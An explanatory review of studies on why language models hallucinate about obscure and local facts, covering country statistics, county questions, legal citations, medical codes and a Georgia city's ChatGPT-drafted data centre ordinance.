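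Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that choose each item in a list based only on the previous one. Each model trained on 10,000 statements about films, giving an actor, a co-star, the title, the director, the genre and the year, and then generated 10,000 of its own. The researchers varied the share of training statements that appeared exactly once from 0% to 100% by changing how often statements repeated. As that share rose, the share of generated statements that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows a rate that far below 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also increased.

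Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about facts it had seen, which cut hallucinations by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. In experiments with larger, more modern models trained on short biographies, the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. Film lists and short biographies are much simpler than web text, so the exact figures may not hold for models trained on web text.

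A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, gives the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. This model never hallucinates, but its δ is close to 1 because real text rarely consists of such replies, so the formula sets no minimum hallucination rate for it. A calibrated base model can also say that it doesn't know, but only about as often as its training text does, and people seldom write about someone's birthday just to say they don't know the date. Later training can teach a model to decline much more often, which is why OpenAI rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. OpenAI attributes their persistence partly to tests that give no credit for declining.

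The bound also leaves many errors unexplained. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get a fact wrong if the fact tends to appear more than once in its training text. Yet BLOOM failed on about three quarters of the questions with about 10 relevant documents. Even allowing for documents that Kandpal and colleagues counted by mistake, many of those answers must have appeared several times. Models also invent books and articles, which Kalai and Vempala find puzzling for the same reason, since real publications usually appear in many places. They suggest that such a model may lack the capacity to store all of its training text. The singleton bound accounts for errors about facts absent from the training text, while the document counts mostly concern facts that were present but that the model did not learn well enough.

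### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Kandpal and colleagues could not tell whether BLOOM had failed to store a fact or had stored it and failed to produce it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel, tries to distinguish these two failures using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

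To test whether a model has stored, or "encoded", a fact, the researchers give it the article's text up to just before the answer. The model must either continue the sentence or answer a question about it. If it is right more than half the time on either task, they count the fact as encoded. The passage resembles what the model would have processed in training, so it should give the model the best chance of recalling a stored fact.

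To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. They asked where Oasis first played and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, each in two wordings. They asked every question eight times and excluded the few replies that declined or gave only part of an answer. A model counted as recalling the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. The researchers then repeated the test with reasoning, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

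Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without reasoning, and 11% to 12% even with it. Smaller models more often failed to encode the facts at all. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, failed to encode 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. As the models grew, the share of facts they had encoded but could not recall rose, reaching 40% without reasoning.

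Popularity affected recall much more than it affected storage. The table compares facts from the most-read and least-read Wikipedia pages in the test.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-read fifth of pages | Least-read fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | about 96% | about 83% |

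Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode 5 or 6 of every 100 facts from the least-read Wikipedia pages, and had encoded another 35 that it could not recall without reasoning. For the most-read pages, the figures were fewer than 1 and about 15. Most of this model's difficulty with obscure Wikipedia facts is therefore in recalling what it has encoded.

The effect of reasoning supports this interpretation. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of those they had not encoded. The questions do not require multi-step deduction, so the intermediate steps most likely help a model find what it has stored. However, a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts it could have used to work out the answer, which would produce a similar difference.

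The direction of a question also affected recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the article and 74% when it was reversed. Reversed questions were no harder when the researchers offered a choice of answers, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference on average.

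The two definitions widen the gap between storage and recall. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds at either of two tasks, but it passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions correctly. The 26% to 34% is therefore the share of facts on which a model fails at least one question, and its error rate on any single question is probably lower. The encoding test also supplies a passage of about 100 words, and a capable model might sometimes guess the answer from it. The researchers screened out facts that looked guessable, and the smallest Gemma failed on 85% of the rest. This suggests that the passage rarely gives the answer away, though a larger model would be better at guessing.

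### Facts outside Wikipedia

For frontier models, these results revise the conclusion that Kandpal and colleagues drew from their document counts. These models can store a fact that few documents state, at least when one of those documents is a Wikipedia article. The earlier conclusion may still have been right for the models of its time, since the smallest Gemma also mostly failed to store such facts.

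Little-read Wikipedia pages are a poor guide to undocumented places. AI companies often repeat Wikipedia's text during training, as Pan, Lu and colleagues note in *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026). A model may therefore train several times on an article that hardly anyone reads, but only once or never on a parish newsletter. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* includes no facts from sources like newsletters, and warns that its findings may not hold for other sources.

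The results do not affect the singleton bound, because it concerns facts that are missing from the training text. Reasoning cannot help a model recall a village hall's opening hours if no training document gave them. If reasoning without a search corrects an error, the model had probably stored the fact. A failure to correct the error is harder to interpret, because the fact may be missing or may be stored but not recalled.

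Pan and colleagues come closer to testing thinly documented facts. They started with web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data and looked for pages that disagreed with each other. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. From 4,127 such conflicts, they produced 1,094 questions, each with at least two documented answers, and put them to 32 models without search.

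The best model, Kimi K3, gave every documented answer to 52.4% of the questions and only some of the documented answers to another 45.3%. It failed on the other 2.4%, either giving no documented answer or including a false one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well. Small models failed far more often, and Qwen3.5-2B failed on 81%.

The low failure rates suggest that frontier models have stored a good deal of information from outside Wikipedia's best-known pages, though the questions are less obscure than their origin implies. The researchers kept a question only if they could confirm each answer in other authoritative sources, such as Wikipedia, so every fact appears on more than one page. Some of the subjects, like Mother Teresa, are famous. A question with two acceptable answers is also easier to get partly right.

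Results by topic are less encouraging for local facts. On average, the models gave complete answers to 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, 12.0% about government and civic affairs, and 6.2% about consumer products and services. They failed outright on about a third of the questions in each of the last two groups. These averages include many small models, so they do not show how often a frontier model would fail on a question about a town council. Pan and colleagues suggest that vote counts and product prices appear less often in training data than prominent people do.

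The number of documents still predicted how well models did. Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their collection that supported each version of a fact and estimated the effect of each count separately. An increase of one standard deviation in pages supporting the more common version was associated with a failure rate 10 percentage points lower. The same increase for the rarer version was associated with a rate of complete answers 15 points higher. These counts are only a proxy for what each model processed in training.

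Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, which suggests that the model had stored many of the second versions but failed to recall them without reasoning. For 206 questions, though, none of the 32 models gave every documented answer, possibly because none had stored the rarer version.

When sources disagree, a model that gives only one version is not hallucinating, since some source supports it. The answer can still mislead, for example by presenting one of two disputed opening dates for a chapel as settled. OpenAI's proof does not cover such cases because it assumes that each question has a single correct answer apart from "I don't know".

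### Medical codes and the choice of what to count

One recent study appears to contradict the link between rarity and hallucination. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to assign codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms, to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They counted a code as a hallucination if it was not in the catalogue's current American edition. When the researchers marked the phrases for the models, 14% of the codes from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were hallucinations, as were 19% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

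The team then estimated how common each medical concept was by counting its mentions in 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate at which models hallucinated its code was -0.0386. Models hallucinated more often on rarer concepts, but frequency accounted for only about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself had no significant effect.

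This is weak evidence against the exposure explanation, because the researchers measured how often doctors mention a concept in hospital notes, whereas a model learns a code from text that prints the code next to the term. For example, many of the phrases that most often led to hallucinated codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV and RDW, which doctors write constantly without adding a SNOMED number. Kandpal and colleagues had found the same thing with trivia questions, where counting the subject alone predicted nothing when the subject and the answer rarely appeared together.

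The choice of statistic may also have hidden part of the effect. Born and colleagues appear to have correlated the raw counts, so a few extremely common concepts could dominate the result. Mallen and colleagues used the logarithm of page views, which prevents this. Emtelligent, the company behind Born and colleagues' study, sells a competing coding system, but this probably had little effect on the reported hallucination rates, because anyone with the catalogue can check whether a code exists.

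Specific concepts, such as a particular form of a disease, led to slightly more hallucinations than general ones, with a correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues think general codes appear more often in training text, which would fit the exposure explanation.

Some of the errors have little to do with rarity. A SNOMED code ends in a check digit, which follows from the earlier digits by a fixed rule. In most of the tests, more than 99% of the malformed codes had the wrong check digit. A model that did not know a code but applied the rule would still have invented a well-formed number. These mistakes resemble miscounting the letters in a word, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to a model poorly suited to the task rather than to facts missing from its training text.

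## The same statistics asked about every country (WorldBench)

Tests such as PopQA ask different questions about different subjects, so a low score on obscure subjects may partly reflect harder questions. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), the first large audit of its kind, reduces this problem by asking for the same 11 statistics about every country. The correct answers come from the World Bank, which publishes figures such as population, unemployment and maternal mortality for nearly all countries, rich and poor.

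Each statistic was available for about 200 countries, which gave 2,225 questions. The researchers asked these questions of 20 models released in 2023, including GPT-4, Gemini and 15 open models. Only one model used search. The prompt included an instruction to reply with only a number and a sample question and answer about Switzerland. The researchers used the average of the World Bank's figures from the latest three years as the correct answer.

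### Errors by region and income

The test measures how far off an answer is, rather than how often a model hallucinates. If a is the model's figure and b is the World Bank's:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Suppose a country has 10 million people. A model that answers 8 million is off by 2 million, and dividing that by the larger figure, 10 million, gives an error of 0.2. An answer of 12.5 million also scores 0.2 (2.5 divided by 12.5). An answer of 100 million scores 0.9, and no answer can score above 1.

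The average error was 0.316 for North America, 0.321 for Europe and Central Asia, and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa, about 1.5 times the North American figure. It rose steadily as income fell, from 0.346 for high-income countries to 0.480 for low-income ones, about 1.4 times as high. It varied almost threefold between individual countries. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, 13 of them European, and the 15 with the highest errors were all low-income.

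The models behind these averages varied widely, with the best at an average error of 0.19 and most near 0.4. But every model's error was at least 0.1 higher in its worst region than in its best, and for nearly all models this gap was far larger than the gap between random groups of countries.

The World Bank's North America region contains only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, so one small territory can noticeably raise its average error. Moayeri and colleagues name Bermuda as an outlier and also report medians, which reduce its influence. The median error was 0.19 for North America and 0.462 for Sub-Saharan Africa, a ratio of 2.4. They left GPT-4 out of this comparison to save money.

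Some models named a source for their figures even though the prompt asked for only a number. In 650 replies that mentioned the World Bank, the average error was 0.465, so the citation did not indicate accuracy. WorldBench concludes that the models invented these citations. But the average doesn't show how many of the 650 citations were false, and one figure that was wrong for the year cited was within 4% of the World Bank's figure for the following year.

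### Other explanations for the gap

The researchers excluded the 11.1% of outputs from which they could not extract a number. They read 450 of these, and 85% contained no usable answer because the model had declined or produced gibberish. They do not say which countries the excluded outputs concerned. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) tested the small model Llama-3 8B on eight measures and found that most of the countries with the highest refusal rates were in Sub-Saharan Africa. If the models in WorldBench behaved similarly, excluding refusals removed many of the questions about Africa that they knew least about, and the gap in knowledge is wider than the published errors suggest. The gap in how often users receive a false figure would be narrower, because a refusal gives no figure.

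Some statistics are also easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone in a high-income country has electricity, so a model that always answered 100% would be almost exactly right about those countries and badly wrong about Chad. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four models' accuracy on a country depended more on the statistic and its true value than on geography. Maternal mortality has the opposite effect in WorldBench, because a small difference can score as a large error. If a rich country has 4 deaths per 100,000 births, an answer of 8 scores an error of 0.5. The regional gap appeared for almost all 11 statistics, so easy guesses about electricity can't be its main cause.

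The sample answer about Switzerland appears to matter more. Moayeri and colleagues checked its effect by repeating the test on open models with Colombia and then Mali as the example.

| Country in the example | North America | Sub-Saharan Africa | Difference | High income | Low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.346 | 0.515 | 0.169 | 0.382 | 0.537 | 0.155 |
| Colombia | 0.356 | 0.485 | 0.129 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.129 |
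| Mali | 0.379 | 0.466 | 0.087 | 0.412 | 0.479 | 0.067 |

WorldBench describes the gap as slightly smaller with Mali as the example, but the difference in average error between the two regions fell by almost half, and the difference between income groups by more than half. Errors were now higher for the Middle East and North Africa and for East Asia and the Pacific than for Sub-Saharan Africa, which had been the worst region. A model that doesn't know a figure probably guesses something close to the example, and a Swiss figure is a poor guess for Niger. Western and high-income countries still had the lowest errors, so the example affects the size of the gap but doesn't fully explain it.

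Official figures for poor countries can be less certain, so a model might look wrong because it learned a different but equally defensible number. WorldBench found that using a single year's figure instead of the three-year average changed the correct answer by only 5.6% on average. The overall pattern also held when the questions specified a year, 2021 or 2016. These checks cover changes over time, but not disagreement between the World Bank, the United Nations and a national government about a given year's figure.

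Web search cut the average error of a Cohere model, the only model that had it, from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. If published figures for poor countries disagreed much more than those for rich ones, search should have left a larger gap. The result comes from only one model, but it suggests that the model did worse on poor countries mostly because it failed to recall figures that were available online.

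WorldBench cannot separate the effect of a country's income from the effect of how much people have written about it. Across countries, error correlated at -0.396 with economic output per worker, but only -0.194 with total output and -0.138 with population. The researchers suspect that the amount of training data plays a large role, although they note that the World Bank's tables, which many models have probably trained on, cover every country. But a poor country's unemployment rate may appear once, in a table, while news articles repeat a rich country's rate many times.

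Income and online activity also tend to rise together. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models predicted survey results better for countries with more internet users and for those with higher incomes. Each measure alone explained a similar share of the variation, up to about a quarter, so neither is clearly the cause.

### Events and lists in newer models

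The models in WorldBench are now obsolete, but regional gaps persist in newer ones. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on news events from 22 countries. Another model wrote the questions from news articles cited in Wikipedia's yearly lists of each country's notable events. The English set has 17,370 questions, including some about events of worldwide importance.

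Accuracy for 12 of the countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the gap reached 41 points for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Part of that gap could be due to how recent the events were. The models' training data ended in 2023 or 2024, and 78% of the Congolese questions concern 2023 to 2025, compared with 31% of the American ones. But on questions about events before 2023, nine countries still trailed by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40 points. These country figures are rough, since only 31 of the English questions about the Congo remain. As in PopQA, refusals counted as wrong.

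Accuracy on the earlier events had a rank correlation of 0.73 with a country's total economic output and 0.15 with its population. Total output mattered more here than in WorldBench, possibly because large economies attract more news coverage, while the World Bank publishes the same statistics for countries of any size.

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests a more demanding kind of recall. It asks models for lists of three to ten items drawn from Wikipedia tables, such as the films that won a particular award. A model's score falls when it omits a correct item or adds a wrong one. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5% without extended reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60.7% with it. Models generally did best on questions about the Americas and worst on those about Africa and Asia.

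The continental results depend on few countries. Of the 9,045 questions, 78% concern the United States. Fifteen other countries have about 120 questions each, and most of the rest have fewer than ten. South Africa and Egypt, two of Africa's largest economies, account for 240 of the roughly 285 African questions, so the African score mostly reflects those two countries. Nigeria, with more than 200 million people, has three questions. Brazil accounts for two thirds of the South American questions.

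Many of the questions about Asia concern Japan and the United Arab Emirates, which are wealthy, so income alone does not easily explain the region's low score. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran point out that all their questions are in English, while facts about many countries appear mainly in local languages. Asking in the local language may not help much alone. In tests by Almeida and colleagues, it changed average accuracy by less than 3% for 10 of 16 countries. It sharply lowered accuracy for Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, where the local languages used, Amharic and Tok Pisin, have little text online.

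### Questions that do not name a country

A model that can state the right fact about a country may still answer for another one. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, introduced LocQA, a set of 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age or the emergency phone number. They translated the questions into 12 languages without naming a country, collected 2,156 answers covering 49 combinations of language and country, and tested 32 models.

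In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of replies. If models had favoured no country, it would still have appeared in 26%, because some countries share the American answer. Indonesia's drinking age, for example, is also 21 in the answer key. Much of the excess is harmless, because in 17.5% of replies the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In another 6.5%, the model gave the American answer instead of the local one. When asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the United States Constitution, September 17, 1787, which is wrong for every French-speaking country in the test.

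Within a language, models favoured countries with more speakers. In Spanish, their answers fit Mexico, Spain or Argentina more often than expected from the answer key, and Honduras or Bolivia less often. Population mattered more here than in the tests of news events, probably because LocQA measures which country a model assumes rather than what it knows about each one.

Naming the country in the question removes the ambiguity, but models still sometimes gave the American answer. Among models that answered more than 70% of these questions correctly, the more accurate ones gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors (a correlation of 0.64). They did not necessarily give it more often overall, because they made fewer errors.

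### Legal questions in three rich cities

Differences between places also appear where neither poverty nor language can explain them. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) compared three models from late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They took 100 problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a Reddit legal advice forum and removed details that revealed where each happened. In one, a tenant is still waiting for a deposit 45 days after moving out.

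For each problem and city, the model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent reply. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, looked up the cited provision. They recorded a minor hallucination if the summary was mostly accurate or the citation was slightly off, and a major one if the error was worse. The published rates are shares of all 300 replies for each city, including those in which the model said no written law applied. The last column excludes those replies.

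| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination | Any, when the model cited a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 68% |

The models invented a whole law in only 0.5% of replies. They usually cited a real law but misstated its content or cited a provision that did not exist.

Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions have more legal texts, law-firm websites and blog posts for models to learn from. California has about 39 million people, compared with 8 million in New South Wales, which includes Sydney. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the law that applies in London covers more people than California's. How each place organises its laws may also matter. The models cited only 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most subjects, compared with 62 for Sydney and 78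 for London.

Models hallucinated in 39% of replies that cited Australia's Fair Work Act, a national employment law, and in all 32 replies that cited the New South Wales tenancy act, a state law. The subject probably accounts for part of this difference, because models also made more errors about housing than about employment in Los Angeles and London. Still, a model's accuracy on national law is poor evidence of its accuracy on state law, and the same may be true of facts about smaller areas, such as the American counties in *LocalBench*.

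## Questions about American counties (LocalBench)

The United States has about 3,100 counties, with populations from under a hundred to about ten million. They are the smallest areas for which official agencies consistently publish social and economic statistics, so researchers can ask the same questions about a farming county as about one with a large city. *LocalBench*, which Zihan Gao, Yifei Xu and Jacob Thebault-Spieker published in November 2025, contains 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 states. The researchers tested 11 models without web search, then retested two of them with it.

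### How the researchers made and marked the questions

Official data supplied 6,120 of the questions, covering 34 statistics and 180 counties. Half of these questions ask for a figure, such as the number of public libraries a county had in 2022, and half ask how two counties compare. Many of the statistics are ones that few residents would know. Ten of the 34, for example, count businesses without employees per 1,000 residents, in sectors such as mining or education.

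Another 4,662 questions come from local news articles published between April 2020 and December 2021. Not every question is about the county it counts towards. *LocalBench* prints one in full, which asks when a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Glacier National Park, Montana (the answer is 2005). The article came from Missoula County, but the park is well to the north, in other counties.

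The remaining 4,000 questions come from threads on local Reddit forums dated January 2024 to March 2025. The question-writing instructions give this example of an acceptable question: "What fungus linked to bird feces raised public health concern in Honolulu?" A model with no information about Honolulu could still guess one of the two fungi usually associated with bird droppings, Histoplasma and Cryptococcus.

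OpenAI's o3 model wrote the news and Reddit questions, each with an answer and a few sentences of context. A version of GPT-4o mini trained on 473 human-labelled examples then checked each question against nine criteria, such as whether it had a single answer and was specific to the county. If a question failed, o3 could rewrite it up to three times. About 95% of the questions were kept. These checks compare a question with its source but don't establish that the source is right. If everyone in a Reddit thread gave the wrong opening date for a bridge, the answer key would probably contain that date. For SimpleQA, by contrast, OpenAI had two people find each answer independently.

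GPT-4o mini also judged the non-numerical answers, and agreed with human judges on 96% of a sample of 200. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the official figure. Suppose 10,300 people in a county voted in 2020 and a model answers 10,000. *WorldBench*, the test of national statistics, would record a small error of 0.03, but *LocalBench* marks the answer wrong. The 2% rule is far too generous for one statistic, the median year in which homeowners moved into their homes, because 2% of 2010 is 40 years and almost any plausible year would pass. If the 34 statistics appear equally often, this one accounts for about 3% of the numerical questions.

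### Accuracy and willingness to answer

The table shows how often ten of the 13 model set-ups answered correctly and how often they gave any answer rather than a blank or "I don't know".

| Model | Non-numerical: correct | Non-numerical: answered | Numerical: correct | Numerical: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 99.6% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 100% | 6.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 92.9% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
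| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 100% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 100% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 91.7% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43.7% | 100% | 8.4% | 91.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 100% | 7.1% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9% | 99.6% | 3.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.3% | 99.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |

No set-up answered more than 56.8% of the non-numerical questions or 15.5% of the numerical ones correctly. The non-numerical scores may somewhat overstate what the models know, because they may include questions about whether one county's figure is higher than another's, which a model can often guess correctly. If so, these comparisons make up about a quarter of the non-numerical questions.

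Without search, every model answered at least 99% of the non-numerical questions, including models that got about three quarters of them wrong. On the numerical questions, if accuracy is measured as a share of all questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would each get 62 out of 1,000 right. GPT-4o would decline 602 and get 336 wrong, while GPT-4.1, the newer model, would decline none and get 938 wrong, almost three times as many.

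*LocalBench* criticizes GPT-4o's low answer rate as "systematic avoidance of numerical reasoning". But for someone who needs to know how many people in a county rent their homes, no answer is better than a wrong number. GPT-4o also seems to have lost little by declining, since about 16% of the figures it did give were right, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

Not all of the 938 wrong answers are hallucinations, because some would have been reasonable estimates that missed the 2% margin. The answer rate also doesn't show whether a model called its figure an estimate. GPT-4.1 therefore hallucinated on at most 94% of all numerical questions.

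LocalBench also asked models how confident they were and correlated their confidence with whether their non-numerical answers were right. The correlation was 0.43 for GPT-4o, 0.35 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and -0.09 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model without search, but its stated confidence did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A correlation doesn't measure whether confidence is too high overall, because a model that was 99% confident when right and 95% confident when wrong could still have a high correlation. Better evidence of overconfidence is that the models answered nearly every question despite their low accuracy.

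Larger models were not much better at the non-numerical questions. In the Qwen3 family of open models, accuracy rose from 22.9% with 8 billion parameters to 27.5% with 14 billion, then stayed at about 27% or 28% up to 235 billion. On the numerical questions, however, the largest Qwen3 model was the best of the five. The researchers conclude that the design of current models is poorly suited to local knowledge, and that the problem is more than a lack of data. Their results don't separate the two explanations, because missing data would also stop accuracy from rising with size. A larger model cannot store a fact that is missing from its training text.

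GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage because its training data ended in October 2023, before the Reddit threads were posted. This may partly explain why it scored 14 points lower than GPT-4.1 on non-numerical questions. All 11 models now have successors. Some newer models decline far more often when they don't know the answer, as Li found with the small GPT-5 models on obscure Wikidata facts, so answer rates may have changed more than accuracy.

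### The effect of web search

Web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 4.3 percentage points, from 52.5% to 56.8%. The abstract of *LocalBench* gives Gemini's gain as 13.6 points, which matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro with search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, without it. The paper also gives a 5.3-point gain on numerical questions. This appears to come from the same mismatch, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% on them with or without search.

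Accuracy alone understates how much search helped Gemini. The next table divides all the non-numerical questions into right, wrong and declined.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 34.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 53.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 57.3% | 7.1% |

With search, Gemini's share of wrong answers fell by 12.6 percentage points, mostly because it declined to answer some questions. GPT-4.1 also declined more often, but it gave more wrong answers than it did without search, and its accuracy fell by 11.4 points. Even if it had known the answer to every question it declined, that would account for only 7.1 points of the drop.

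The researchers suggest that GPT-4.1 was worse at filtering out poor local pages and at handling pages that conflicted with what it had learned in training, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that their limit of 256 tokens per reply, or roughly 190 words, cut some answers short, because a model that quotes from web pages may use more than that.

On numerical questions, search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 6.2% to 15.5%, but the model still got about three quarters of them wrong. The figures came from published official datasets, so the model failed either to find the right table or to read the right number from it. Local questions whose answers appear only in a newsletter or forum thread pose a different problem for search, because there may be no good page to find.

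### Rural and urban counties

*LocalBench* has 3,793 questions about rural counties, 4,166 about suburban ones and 6,823 about urban ones, but does not report accuracy for each group. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) compared rural and urban places using more than 12,000 questions from the same three kinds of source. Models did worse on rural places when the questions came from local news, and worse on urban places when they came from social media. The abstract does not give the size of either gap.

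So models did not always do worse on rural places. Gao and Thebault-Spieker attribute the news result to a shortage of text about rural areas, and the social media result to the slang and hard-to-follow conversations in big-city forums. The questions may also differ, because a busy city forum has enough threads to produce questions about a single bus stop or block of flats, while a small county's forum may mostly discuss the one school and the main road.

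The study also found that models answered concrete, physical questions better than "relational" and "cognitive" ones, which concern community ties and local understanding. *LocalBench* applies these labels loosely. It classes the percentage of cropland that farmers fertilise as cognitive, and the percentage of residents who are Hispanic as a measure of emotional connection. A low score on "relational" questions may therefore mean only that a model failed to recall some census figures.

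The "suburban" label in *LocalBench* is misleading too. It covers counties with codes 4 to 6 on the Department of Agriculture's nine-point scale, and the department classes every county coded 4 or higher as non-metropolitan. Most suburbs of large cities are in the urban group. The rural and suburban groups together are therefore a better measure of how models do on small towns than either group alone.

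The test probably leaves out the counties that models know least about. For the official statistics, LocalBench sampled from the 681 counties with data for all 34 measures, which excludes more than three quarters of American counties. It balanced that sample between the three groups, but 55% of the news and Reddit questions concern urban counties and 20% rural ones. A county appears in those questions only if it has a news outlet in the archive or a local forum. All the text was in English, so the questions also miss what people write in Spanish or Native American languages.

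Better search can't find information that nobody has written down. *Collective Narrative Grounding* (Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) proposes collecting residents' stories about their community and turning them into structured records that an AI system can use. This would add documents where few exist, though someone would still have to check the stories.

### Ordinances in Kingsland, Georgia

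A model can also get a place wrong when the user supplies a document about somewhere else. Kingsland is a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, and Lee Spell has been its city manager since 2014. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) draws on 1,974 of Spell's ChatGPT sessions, which Spell released to the reporter Steven Hsieh after a public records request. All the sessions came from a free account, which gives access to fewer models than a paid one.

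In December 2025, Spell found data centre regulations proposed in DeKalb County, which includes about a tenth of Atlanta, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the final text. One council member praised the work without knowing who had written it, and the council then passed the regulations 3–0 in March 2026.

Kingsland's ordinance limited data centres of more than 100,000 square feet to light and heavy industrial zones. The city's code has no heavy industrial zone, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). ChatGPT most likely took the zone from DeKalb County's rules. DeKalb's *Data Center Text Amendment* lists a "Heavy Industrial (M-2)" district. An earlier draft from November 2025 (DeKalb County, 2025) calls the same district "Industrial (M-2)", so ChatGPT may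 have added the word "heavy". Both documents pair it with a light industrial district, as Kingsland's ordinance does.

The result is still a false statement about Kingsland, because anyone reading the ordinance would assume the city has such a zone. But the mistake resembles one GPT-3 made in the PopQA tests, when it took a birthplace from a page about the wrong man. Checking the draft against Kingsland's list of zones would have caught the mistake, which a closed-book test would not detect.

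In May, News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported that the city was considering a 90-day suspension, partly to work out how the ordinance fitted its zoning regulations. The council had also passed the ordinance without the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions, although Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary. The city, not ChatGPT, was responsible for that omission. The council later rescinded the ordinance, as Downing (2026) reported in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. In June, DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment Update* announced that the county's commissioners had voted down the proposal there.

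ChatGPT may have come closer to inventing local details in a second ordinance, on preventing used water from flowing back into the public supply. It offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, add a list of fees and write a guide for staff, and Raw Story reports that Spell accepted every offer. The city adopted the package within two weeks, almost unchanged. According to Downing, Kingsland's water superintendent did not recognise one of the fees and said another, a $25 annual registration fee, was a mistake and should have been a one-time charge.

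ChatGPT could have made up these fees or taken them from another city's rules, since such rules are common online. Either way, a fee in a draft law is a proposal, so it isn't false in the way that a reference to a non-existent zone is. Once the city approved the package, the annual charge became official, even though the superintendent considered it an error.

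## Restaurant recommendations in 304 city neighbourhoods

A county can contain dozens of towns, so *LocalBench* scores do not show how well models know any one part of a town. Chen and colleagues tested smaller areas by asking models to recommend restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods: 88 in Houston, 77 in Chicago, 71 in New York, 42 in San Francisco and 26 in Boston. They released the audit in July 2026 with three models and later revised it to cover five. The revised version uses nearly a million queries. About half are open questions, and the rest include a list of real restaurants to choose from.

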